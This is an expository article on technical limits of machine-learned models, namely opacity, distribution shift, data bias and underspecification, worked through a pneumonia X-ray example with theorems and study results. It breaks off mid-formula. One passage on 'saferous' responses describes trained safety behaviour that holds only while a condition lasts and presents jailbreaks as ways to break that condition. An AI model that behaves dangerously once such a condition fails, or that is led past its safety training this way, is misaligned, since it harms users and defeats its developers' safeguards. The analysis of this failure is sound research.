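# Opacity, unreliability under distribution shift and data bias as technical limits of learned models

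## How models are learned and what counts as a limit of learning

In machine learning, a procedure fits a computer program to examples, so nobody has to write down the rules the program follows. The result is a learned model, a function from inputs (an image, a patient record, a stretch of text) to outputs (a diagnosis, a risk score, the next word) whose numerical settings, called parameters, come from data. Using such models raises three difficulties: people often cannot follow how a model gets from an input to an output, a model can fail when the data it is used on differ from its training data, and flaws in the training data reappear in the predictions. All three are commonly called "limits" of the technology, but the word covers very different claims, from mathematical proofs to complaints about rushed projects.

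### From written rules to fitted parameters

Most ordinary software follows rules that programmers write. In an online shop, for example, programmers decide that a click on "add to cart" creates an entry linking the customer to the product, and they handle odd cases such as a purchase with an empty cart. This approach fails for tasks that people can do without knowing how they do them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues) gives the example of a phone that must respond to a wake word such as "Alexa". The microphone delivers roughly 44,000 numbers a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably detects the word from those numbers. But people can recognise the word, so they can label recordings for a learning procedure to use.

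The difference also determines where errors come from. *10 Misunderstandings About Machine Learning*, a leaflet from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), contrasts learned models with older systems whose rules people coded by hand. Accuracy depends on the quality of the rules in a hand-coded system and on the dataset in a learned model.

A hypothetical hospital wants a model to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. Its method follows that of Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who trained such models on X-rays from American hospitals and reported the results in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Each training example pairs an input with a label. The input is an X-ray shrunk to a grid of 224 by 224 points, which gives 50,176 brightness values. The label is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The model computes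 the probability of pneumonia from the brightness values and its parameters, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction* likens to knobs that someone can turn.

Turning the knobs well requires a measure of error, the loss. Zech and colleagues used a common one, cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the patient has pneumonia and the model put the probability at 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Had the model put it at 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. Training means looking for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

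$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is the $i$-th X-ray, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss. The usual search method is gradient descent. At each step it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower that loss. The steps repeat until the loss stops improving. The procedure accepts any parameter setting that lowers the average loss, whether or not that setting reflects anything about lungs or bacteria.

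The pneumonia model is a neural network, which is made up of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A large language model is a very large neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Its examples are stretches of text, and in the first stage the label is the word or fragment that comes next.

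### The held-out test and the assumption behind it

A low training loss is little evidence by itself that a model works, because a model with enough parameters could in effect memorize the answer for every training image and be useless on new patients. Developers therefore hold some data back from training. Zech and colleagues divided the patients at two of their hospital systems into 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings such as when to stop, and 20% for a final test. They split the data by patient rather than by image, which prevents a model from scoring well by recognizing someone whose other X-rays it was trained on. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

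The test score estimates the model's expected loss over all the cases that could come from the same source, which nobody can compute directly. Because the model stays fixed during the test, the score is an ordinary sample average with the usual sampling error. If the true error rate is 10% and the test covers 2,000 patients with one image each, the measured rate will fall between about 8.7% and 11.3% in 95 tests out of 100.

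That reasoning assumes that the training examples come from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) points out that the standard theory allows this distribution to take any form, but requires that the examples be drawn from it independently and that it stay the same over time. Handwritten digits from many different writers meet the independence condition well enough, but chemical compounds with known medical uses do not, because chemists chose which compounds to test.

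The most important requirement is that later cases come from the same distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter explains that a sample from one distribution gives no basis for predicting under a different one without a further assumption linking the two. The hospital cannot check this requirement with its own test set, because those images come from the same files as the training images and so match the training distribution whether or not next year's patients do.

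### The three difficulties in the pneumonia model

Suppose the model passes its test and the hospital starts using it. A doctor asks why one patient got a probability of 0.8. The developers can print every parameter and intermediate number, and in principle they could redo the arithmetic by hand, but they still could not give her a useful answer. This is opacity, the inability of people to follow how a model gets from input to output, even with full access to it. Opacity differs from secrecy because a company could end the secrecy by publishing its model, but that would not give the doctor an explanation she could use.

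A second hospital then buys the model. Its X-ray machines are a different make, its patients are younger, and fewer of them have pneumonia. Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on is a distribution shift. There are several kinds of shift, and they allow different remedies. The model may work as well as before or much worse, and the first hospital's test score is not enough to tell which. A shift can also occur at the first hospital, when it replaces its scanners or a new disease appears. As AEPD notes, a deployed model that no one trains further does not learn from incoming data, however much there is.

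The third difficulty arises before training, when the labels are made. Hospital archives hold images and written reports, and someone has to convert the reports into labels of one or zero. For one of the hospitals in their study, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand, then used them to train a program that labelled the rest. Those labels depend on both what the radiologist wrote and how the program classified it. If radiologists tend to overlook early pneumonia in one group of patients, some of those patients will be wrongly labelled as not having it, and a model that fits the labels perfectly will miss the same cases. This is data bias, a systematic difference between what the training data record and what the developers want the model to predict.

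The word "systematic" matters in that definition because errors in one direction do not average out in a large dataset, as random errors largely do. AEPD lists the belief that training data must be free of errors as a misunderstanding. The held-out test does not reveal systematic errors, since its labels come from the same reports. Gaps in the data can cause similar harm. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a skin cancer detector whose training images included no black skin.

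Opacity makes data bias and unreliability under distribution shift harder to detect. The training data may contain several cues that predict the label equally well, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters which of them the model learned to use.

### Three strengths of claim

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists five "fundamental limitations" of large language models, including hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. It then distinguishes cases where greater scale helps, where its benefit levels off and where it cannot help. Opacity, distribution shift and data bias need to be sorted in a similar way, because a limit that no learner could overcome calls for a different response from one that a hospital could have avoided by hiring another radiologist.

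The strongest kind of claim is a proof that a limit holds for every possible learner under stated assumptions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any method that uses only height will be wrong about at least 40% of people of that height. More data or a larger network will not reduce this error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of claim about text. For each task, it derives a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed at any scale. The ceiling depends on how much the output still varies once the input is known.

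Results like these apply only where their assumptions hold. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim", and they found some theorems too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. They list the "unexplainability" of AI as unproven and note that the argument for it equates an explanation with a proof. Changing the description of a problem can also change the limit. In the height example, the 40% floor may drop if the learner is given a second measurement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added.

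A weaker claim concerns the tendencies of present training methods. Image classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a network that labelled a photograph "typewriter keyboard" with a certainty of 83%. No theorem implies that every learner must behave this way. Some methods abstain when a case is too uncertain, and better training might produce more accurate confidence estimates. Even a persistent, widespread tendency can disappear with the next method, so evidence for it has to come from experiments, whose results can become outdated.

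The weakest claim is that a system falls short for lack of money or care. *Why Code, Why Now*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of two coins, one landing heads 49% of the time and the other 51%. Telling them apart is always possible, but it takes thousands of flips. By a standard calculation, about 6,800 flips are enough to identify the right coin 95% of the time. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be careless labels that three radiologists could correct in a few months if someone paid them to reread the X-rays.

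Whether a difficulty is a proven limit or an easily fixed shortfall can depend on which data the learner may have. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a very small example, which can be adapted to hospitals. In the hospital version, all the training data comes from hospital A, and hospital B puts a stamp on its X-rays that A has never used. The stamp means either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", with even odds. A million more records from A would leave those odds unchanged for any learner, but one labelled X-ray from B would show what the stamp means. The limit is therefore a theorem for a learner restricted to A's records, but a learner that can get data from B can easily overcome it.

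The example still works if the stamp is right only 90% of the time. Suppose uncertainty is measured on a scale where complete ignorance about a fair coin counts as 0.69. The part that knowing the stamp's meaning would remove starts at 0.37. By Young's bound, that part is no more than about 0.006 after ten labelled X-rays from B, while records from A never reduce it. Young therefore divides a model's uncertainty into three parts: noise that remains even with full knowledge of how the labels arise, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from another source would remove. The textbook definition of reducible uncertainty, the part that goes away "given enough data", omits the third part because it assumes the extra data come from the same source. A claim about a limit therefore has to state what is held fixed, whether that is the inputs, the source of the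 data, the training method or the budget.

### Where privacy comes in

X-rays contain information about patients, so their use can fall under data protection laws, which govern the use of information about identifiable people. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to AEPD, the rules require a legal basis and a clear purpose for any use of personal data, including later uses that go beyond the first purpose. The amount of data must be proportionate to the purpose, and AEPD considers it disproportionate to add a great deal of personal data to a training set for a slight gain in performance. Whoever uses the data must keep them secure, be accountable for compliance, and give people meaningful information about the system's logic and its expected consequences for them. The rules do not always require each person's consent. Under American research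 rules, the review board for Zech and colleagues' study waived patient consent because the study used existing records and the board judged the risk minimal.

Rules of this kind can plausibly make data scarcer, which may contribute to a model's failures. Two thought experiments test whether it does. In the first, the model looks for cracks in images of welded pipes instead of pneumonia in images of chests, so the data concern no person. In the second, the data still concern patients, but the hospital may lawfully use every existing record. If the difficulty remains in both cases, its source lies outside privacy law. If it shrinks once every record is open to use, the access rules were partly responsible. However, legal permission only gives access to existing records, and does not add a scan that no one took or correct a diagnosis that a radiologist missed.

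## Why training data fit many different models

A trained model produces an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. For any finite set of examples, many functions fit every example but differ on other inputs, so the training method has to select one by some criterion other than fit to the examples. Philosophers discussed this problem before machine learning took its present form. It explains how a model can pass its held-out test and then fail on a new kind of input.

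### Grue and the red pixel

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented colour word "grue". *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) defines "grue" as green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours from 2030 onward.

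Goodman argued that whether a word seems contrived depends on the words a language starts with. "Grue" seems contrived to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green after that. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" contrived, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen from then on.

Aaronson and colleagues apply the puzzle to an image classifier. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. Then someone gives it photos in which that pixel is yellow. The rule "cat or dog" fits the training photos perfectly, but so does the same rule with its answers reversed whenever the pixel is not red:

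| Animal in the photo | Top-left pixel | In the training data? | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | yes | cat | cat |
| dog | red | yes | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | no | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | no | dog | cat |

A network can represent the reversed rule almost as easily as the plain one. The held-out test cannot separate the two rules either, because the test photos come from the same collection and also have red pixels. The standard theory of learning gives no reason to think a real network would avoid the reversed rule, though nobody seriously expects one to learn it.

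The general argument has four steps:

1. A training set has finitely many examples, and it gives the correct answers only for the kinds of input it contains.
2. For any kind of input that it lacks, there are at least two functions that fit every training example and disagree on that kind.
3. These functions get the same training loss and the same held-out score, because both measures use only the kinds of input that the data contain.
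4. A learning method that returns one of these functions rather than another therefore relies on something besides the data.

Step 2 fails for a type of model that cannot represent the reversed rule, but that restriction would come from the developer's choice of model and not from the photos. Step 3 assumes that nobody adds data from another source. One labelled photo with a yellow pixel would rule out the reversed rule in the table, much as one labelled X-ray from hospital B showed what its stamp meant. But a rule that reverses its answers for green pixels would still fit. New data remove some ambiguities, and the argument still applies to whatever the enlarged dataset lacks.

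Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a version of grue for AI safety in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If developers train a system on safe responses and the condition holds throughout training, they have trained it on saferous responses just as much as on safe ones. In their view, most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety training) can count as ways of breaking such a condition.

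### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known formal version of this argument in 1996, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and count the share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training set. Averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight, this error is the same for every learning method. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a finite version by counting. If a training set $D$ covers $m$ of the $n$ possible inputs, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit it. At any input outside $D$, each of the $k$ labels is correct under exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those functions. Whatever model $A(D)$ the method returns, its average error on unseen inputs is therefore

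$$\frac{1}{k^{n-m}}\sum_{f\ \text{fits}\ D} \text{err}_{\text{unseen}}(A(D), f) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

which is what random guessing would achieve.

The photos are a small Boolean example with four possible inputs (cat or dog, red or yellow) and two labels. Training covers only the two red inputs, so four functions fit the training data, and any of them could be correct. They label the yellow cat and the yellow dog, respectively, as cat and dog, dog and cat, cat and cat, or dog and dog. A model that follows the plain rule makes 0, 2, 1 and 1 mistakes in these four cases, an average of one mistake on the two yellow photos. The reversed rule makes 2, 0, 1 and 1 mistakes, also an average of one. A model that answers "cat" to every photo has the same average on the yellow photos.

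The usual objection to the theorem is that it averages over worlds unlike ours. Almost all the functions in the average have no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets share a kind of simple structure, that neural networks favour the same kind, and that this is why one type of model can succeed in many fields. The objection is a good answer to anybody who takes the theorem to prove that learning cannot work. The figure of one half in the example comes entirely from weighting all the functions equally, which no one has to accept.

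The objection does not affect the four-step argument, though, because that argument uses no weighting. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data are simple in some sense, but they ask what the simplicity is relative to. In their example, inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the data map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 maps to 0. But the function $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits all three points, and it maps 0 to 9. Learning theorists recommend choosing from a small family of functions to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. But the family of straight lines and the family of cubics that begin with $x^3 - 4x^2$ each have 361 members here, so size gives no reason to choose the lines.

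Success on earlier problems cannot establish that a method will work on the next one, because that is itself a prediction from finite data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument applies to this prediction too. They illustrate it with a toy version of evolution in which each creature computes one function and dies if it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation is an even mixture of all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if the starting population already favoured some functions over others.

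An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one model over another that fits the data equally well. In a neural network, it comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting values of the parameters, the size of the training steps and the length of training. Developers choose some of these to suit the task and many because they make training run smoothly.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

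D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the bias often settles unseen cases differently from one training run to the next. Developers therefore cannot rely on studying one trained model to learn what the bias is. The researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training and test data do not determine which of many equally accurate models a training run returns.

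The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days both give 0.2, so both fit the early counts. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

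For their main experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, by starting from one network already trained on about 300 million images and varying only the random choices in the last stage of training. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in a particular way. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

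| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much as on the standard test, and a copy's standard score barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. This spread was still small next to the average drop of 56 points. All the copies dropped substantially, so random seeds explain only a little of the drop in this experiment. D'Amour and colleagues call the method conservative because changing the seed produces only some of the equally accurate models, and others might do much better or much worse.

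The researchers also found models in other applications that scored similarly on standard tests but behaved differently in other ways, though the strength of the evidence varied. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten models for skin conditions. Their accuracy varied between skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one type (p = 0.03), and the researchers treated that finding as exploratory. Among 100 language models that worked out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

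The problem affects linear models as well as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. All predicted about equally well for British patients. Their ranking on those patients was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds.

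Underspecification differs from a conflict between the test score and good behaviour. Such a conflict arises when a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training distribution, so every model with the highest possible score must use it. Under underspecification, a model with the right behaviour may score the same as the others, so developers could have it without losing any accuracy, but standard training and testing give them no way to select it.

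### What this means for a person judged by one model

Statisticians call the collection of almost equally good models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, define such a set formally, though under another name. Someone first chooses a dataset $S$, a family of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model $f$ from the family then belongs to the set if

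$$L(S, f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(S, g) \le \varepsilon$$

where $L(S, f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the data. The set contains every model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Its size depends on the tolerance and on the family of models, both of which somebody has to choose.

Suppose a bank has two models for deciding on loans, and each is wrong about 10% of applicants. If they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants despite having identical test scores. When one of these applicants is refused, the bank can truthfully tell her that its model is as accurate as any it could have used, but that does not explain why she was refused. The reason may be the random seed used in training. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet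 test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

The bank can look for such cases by training several models and comparing their decisions. If the models disagree about an applicant, the data and the method don't determine the decision, and a person could review it. The bank can conclude less from agreement, because all the models may rely on the same misleading cue. Even when equally accurate models make the same decisions, explanations of which features mattered can differ between them.

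### When a preference for few features is enough

Aaronson and colleagues offer a partial way out. They prove that a preference for functions of few features makes learning safe under some distribution shifts, including shifts to inputs that never occurred in training. Each input has $n$ features. A function is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $f$ be the true function and $h$ the learned one, and suppose both are $k$-sparse. The theorem requires a number of training examples $m$ of the order of

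$$m \approx \frac{d + k \log n}{\varepsilon}$$

up to a constant and a further logarithmic factor. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the developer will accept. The number $d$ measures how flexible the functions are once someone has fixed the $k$ features. Technically it is a bound on their VC dimension, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way.

With that many independent examples, it is very likely that every $k$-sparse function that fits all of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any distribution in which the features used by $f$ or $h$ take each combination of values as often as they did in training, even if all the other features change completely. This is because whether $f$ and $h$ disagree about an input depends only on the features they use, so they disagree exactly as often as they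 did in training.

The term $k \log n$ accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For $k = 5$, it is about 35 with a thousand features and about 69 with a million (using natural logarithms). A second version of the theorem relaxes the exact match and assumes only that any event on the relevant features with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in use had at least a fraction $r$ of that probability in training. The required sample then grows roughly in proportion to $1/r$, so $r = 0.1$ requires about ten times as many examples as $r = 1$.

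In the photo example, the plain rule uses one feature, the animal, and the reversed rule uses two, so only a learner allowed to use two features can return the reversed rule. The theorem then covers that rule only for photos whose top-left pixel is still red. The distributions therefore have to match on the features that $h$ uses as well as those that $f$ uses. If they matched only on the animal, the reversed rule could fit every training photo and be wrong about every photo with a yellow top-left pixel.

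The theorem replaces the question "will this model work elsewhere?" with several assumptions, and training data alone cannot confirm them:

- The true function is sparse in the features at hand. Both rules fit the red photos, so those photos cannot show whether the truth depends on one feature or two.
- The true function stays the same in use. No record from the past can establish this.
- The relevant features have a matching distribution in use. Developers can read off which features a simple learned model uses, and can compare their distribution with unlabelled data from the new site. But they do not know which features the truth uses.
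- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Raginsky and Recht argue that nobody can verify assumptions of this kind even in principle.

Goodman's answer also applies to the choice of features. "Green" depends only on the type of stone, while "grue" depends on the stone and the date. But someone could describe each stone by the date and by a feature that changes its meaning in 2030, and then "grue" would be the sparser rule. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the world comes already divided into distinguished features. They also extend the theorem to functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference, but a redefinition like grue is not a rotation. Their assumption is demanding for images. A camera records pixels rather than features such as "cat or dog", so the theorem helps only once something has turned the pixels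 into suitable features.

An experiment in the same paper shows how little a held-out test can reveal about this. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 2024 census data to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. They varied how strongly the training method penalized using many columns of data, and measured accuracy as the average of the accuracies for the two income groups.

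| Columns used (average) | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns score about the same in California but differ by more than nine points in Texas. A developer who chose the model with the highest Californian score would have picked the one with 449 columns and lost little, but the Californian scores gave no reason to avoid the one with 702. The researchers present the result as an association between sparsity and performance. The result does not verify the theorem's matching condition, because they measured each column's shift separately and do not know which features the true function uses.

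### Whether a shortcut is the learner's fault

Preferring simple rules can also lead to the wrong one. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general, and a rule based on it may be simpler than the true one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is shorter than the true one but agrees with it on every training input. One true rule in the paper accepts only strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If every wrong string in training had its digits out of order, the rule "zeros, then ones", which requires no counting, would fit just as well. A learner that preferred the shortest rule would choose it and wrongly accept three zeros followed by five ones.

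A classifier may tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues use this example to ask whether such a choice is a defect of the learning method or the best inference that the data allow. Their standard for the best possible inference comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its ideal predictor treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. It gives a program of $b$ bits a starting weight of about $2^{-b}$, then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. Over a data sequence of any length, its total loss exceeds that of any 100-bit program by at most about 100 bits.

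The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's objection returns once more. Ebtekar and colleagues reply by giving the predictor access to everything the learner already has, such as existing software, datasets and languages. They write this background information as $q$, the predictor as $M^q$ and a rival with program $p$ as $\mu_p$. For any data $x$ they prove that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + c$$

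where $L$ is total loss, $c$ is a fixed constant and $MI^q(p : x)$ is the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the background does not. A rival can win by a wide margin only if someone has already put part of the answer into it. They also prove that no short program can be expected to generate such information from nothing.

This gives the question about the birds a definite meaning. If $M^q$ would avoid the mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If $M^q$ would also rely on the water, the algorithm is not at fault, and the developers need to work out what they know about birds that the training data leave out. This second case could easily arise, because a shortcut rule 20 bits shorter than the true rule starts with about a million times its weight. Data that both rules fit perfectly never change that ratio, but a single photo of a water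 bird on land could.

Nobody can run this test exactly, because no computer can calculate $M^q$. Researchers also disagree about how closely real networks approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern systems roughly approximate universal induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that the theory will help much in explaining why deep networks generalize, because it leaves open which situations and data their inductive biases suit. Even a good approximation could fail in rare environments, where *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports poor worst-case performance despite strong average performance.

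The guarantee also assumes that the learner is given the correct answer after each prediction. Such a learner may misclassify the first yellow-pixel photo and then adjust. If no one retrains a hospital's pneumonia model, it can repeat a mistake for every patient of the new kind.

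## Kinds of distribution shift and what can be guaranteed under them

How much a change in patients affects a hospital's model depends on whether the change is in who comes in, how common the disease is, or what a given X-ray indicates. Statisticians separate these cases because they allow different guarantees and corrections.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the correct output. Their joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every pairing of the two, and it factors in two ways:

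$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Here $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each output for a given input, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the probability of each input among cases with a given output.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the pneumonia example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More of the patients are elderly, but a given X-ray means the same as before |
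| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes rarer, but the X-rays of sick patients look as they did, and so do those of healthy ones |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | sometimes $P(X)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so some X-rays get a different label |

The names vary. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), for instance, calls label shift "prior probability shift".

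The categories also overlap. If pneumonia becomes rarer and nothing else changes, that is a label shift. But a patient with a given shadow on an X-ray is then less likely to have pneumonia, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed and the case also fits the formula for concept shift. The term "concept shift" is more useful if it is kept for cases where $P(X \mid Y)$ changes as well, because the two kinds of shift need different corrections. A hospital can correct for a label shift once it knows the new prevalence, but it needs new labels if the definition of the disease changes.

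### How the error changes when the model does not

Suppose the pneumonia model is wrong about 2% of X-rays taken in the radiology department and 30% of those taken at the bedside with a portable machine. At the first hospital, 95% of X-rays come from the department, so the overall error is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%$$

At a second hospital, half the X-rays are bedside ones, and the error is $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 16\%$. The model handles each kind of image exactly as well as before. This covariate shift is fairly harmless because anyone who had recorded the two error rates separately could have calculated the 16% before buying the model.

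Label shift can do damage that does not appear in the error rate. Suppose the model flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| | 20% have pneumonia | 2% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
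| Share of flagged patients who are sick | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

The last row shows the positive predictive value, which a doctor needs to know when the model flags a patient. It falls from 69% to 16% even though the model's accuracy is 90% at both hospitals.

The second hospital can find this out without labelling any X-rays. The model flags 11.6% of the hospital's patients. If sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, the prevalence $p$ must satisfy $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.116$, which gives $p = 2\%$, and the corrected predictive value follows. But the calculation depends on sensitivity and specificity being unchanged. The model would also flag 11.6% of patients at a hospital with no pneumonia if its specificity had fallen to 88.4%.

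### A bound on the error after a shift

In both examples someone knew exactly what had changed. Without that knowledge, a guarantee has to rest on some measure of how different the two distributions are. Raginsky and Recht write such guarantees in a general form, in which the error on new data is at most the error on old data plus a measure of dissimilarity. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the distribution in use the target, $T$. For every model $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$ of yes-or-no classifiers, they prove that

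$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error on the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which the ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares only the inputs. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Because the divergence doesn't depend on the correct answers, developers can estimate it from unlabelled data. They mix inputs from both hospitals and train a classifier to tell which hospital each one came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, the measured divergence is near zero.

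The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single model in the family achieves. A large $\lambda$ means that no model in the family performs well at both hospitals, so training on one cannot be expected to produce a good model for the other. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that developers with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source model.

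To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound can be far above the true error because the divergence is determined by the worst pair of models in the family, whether or not anyone would use them. In the bedside example, the share of bedside X-rays rises from 5% to 50%. If the family contains two models that disagree on exactly those X-rays, half the divergence is 45 points. The bound is then 48.4% plus $\lambda$, while the true error is 16%. In the example where the red pixel turns yellow, a family that includes rules reading that pixel has the largest possible divergence,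 and the bound allows an error of 100%. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the condition for a useful guarantee is virtually never met in the cases people care about.

The estimate itself adds to the problem. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each side, a family of VC dimension $d$ and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee needs an extra term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log 40}{m}}$$

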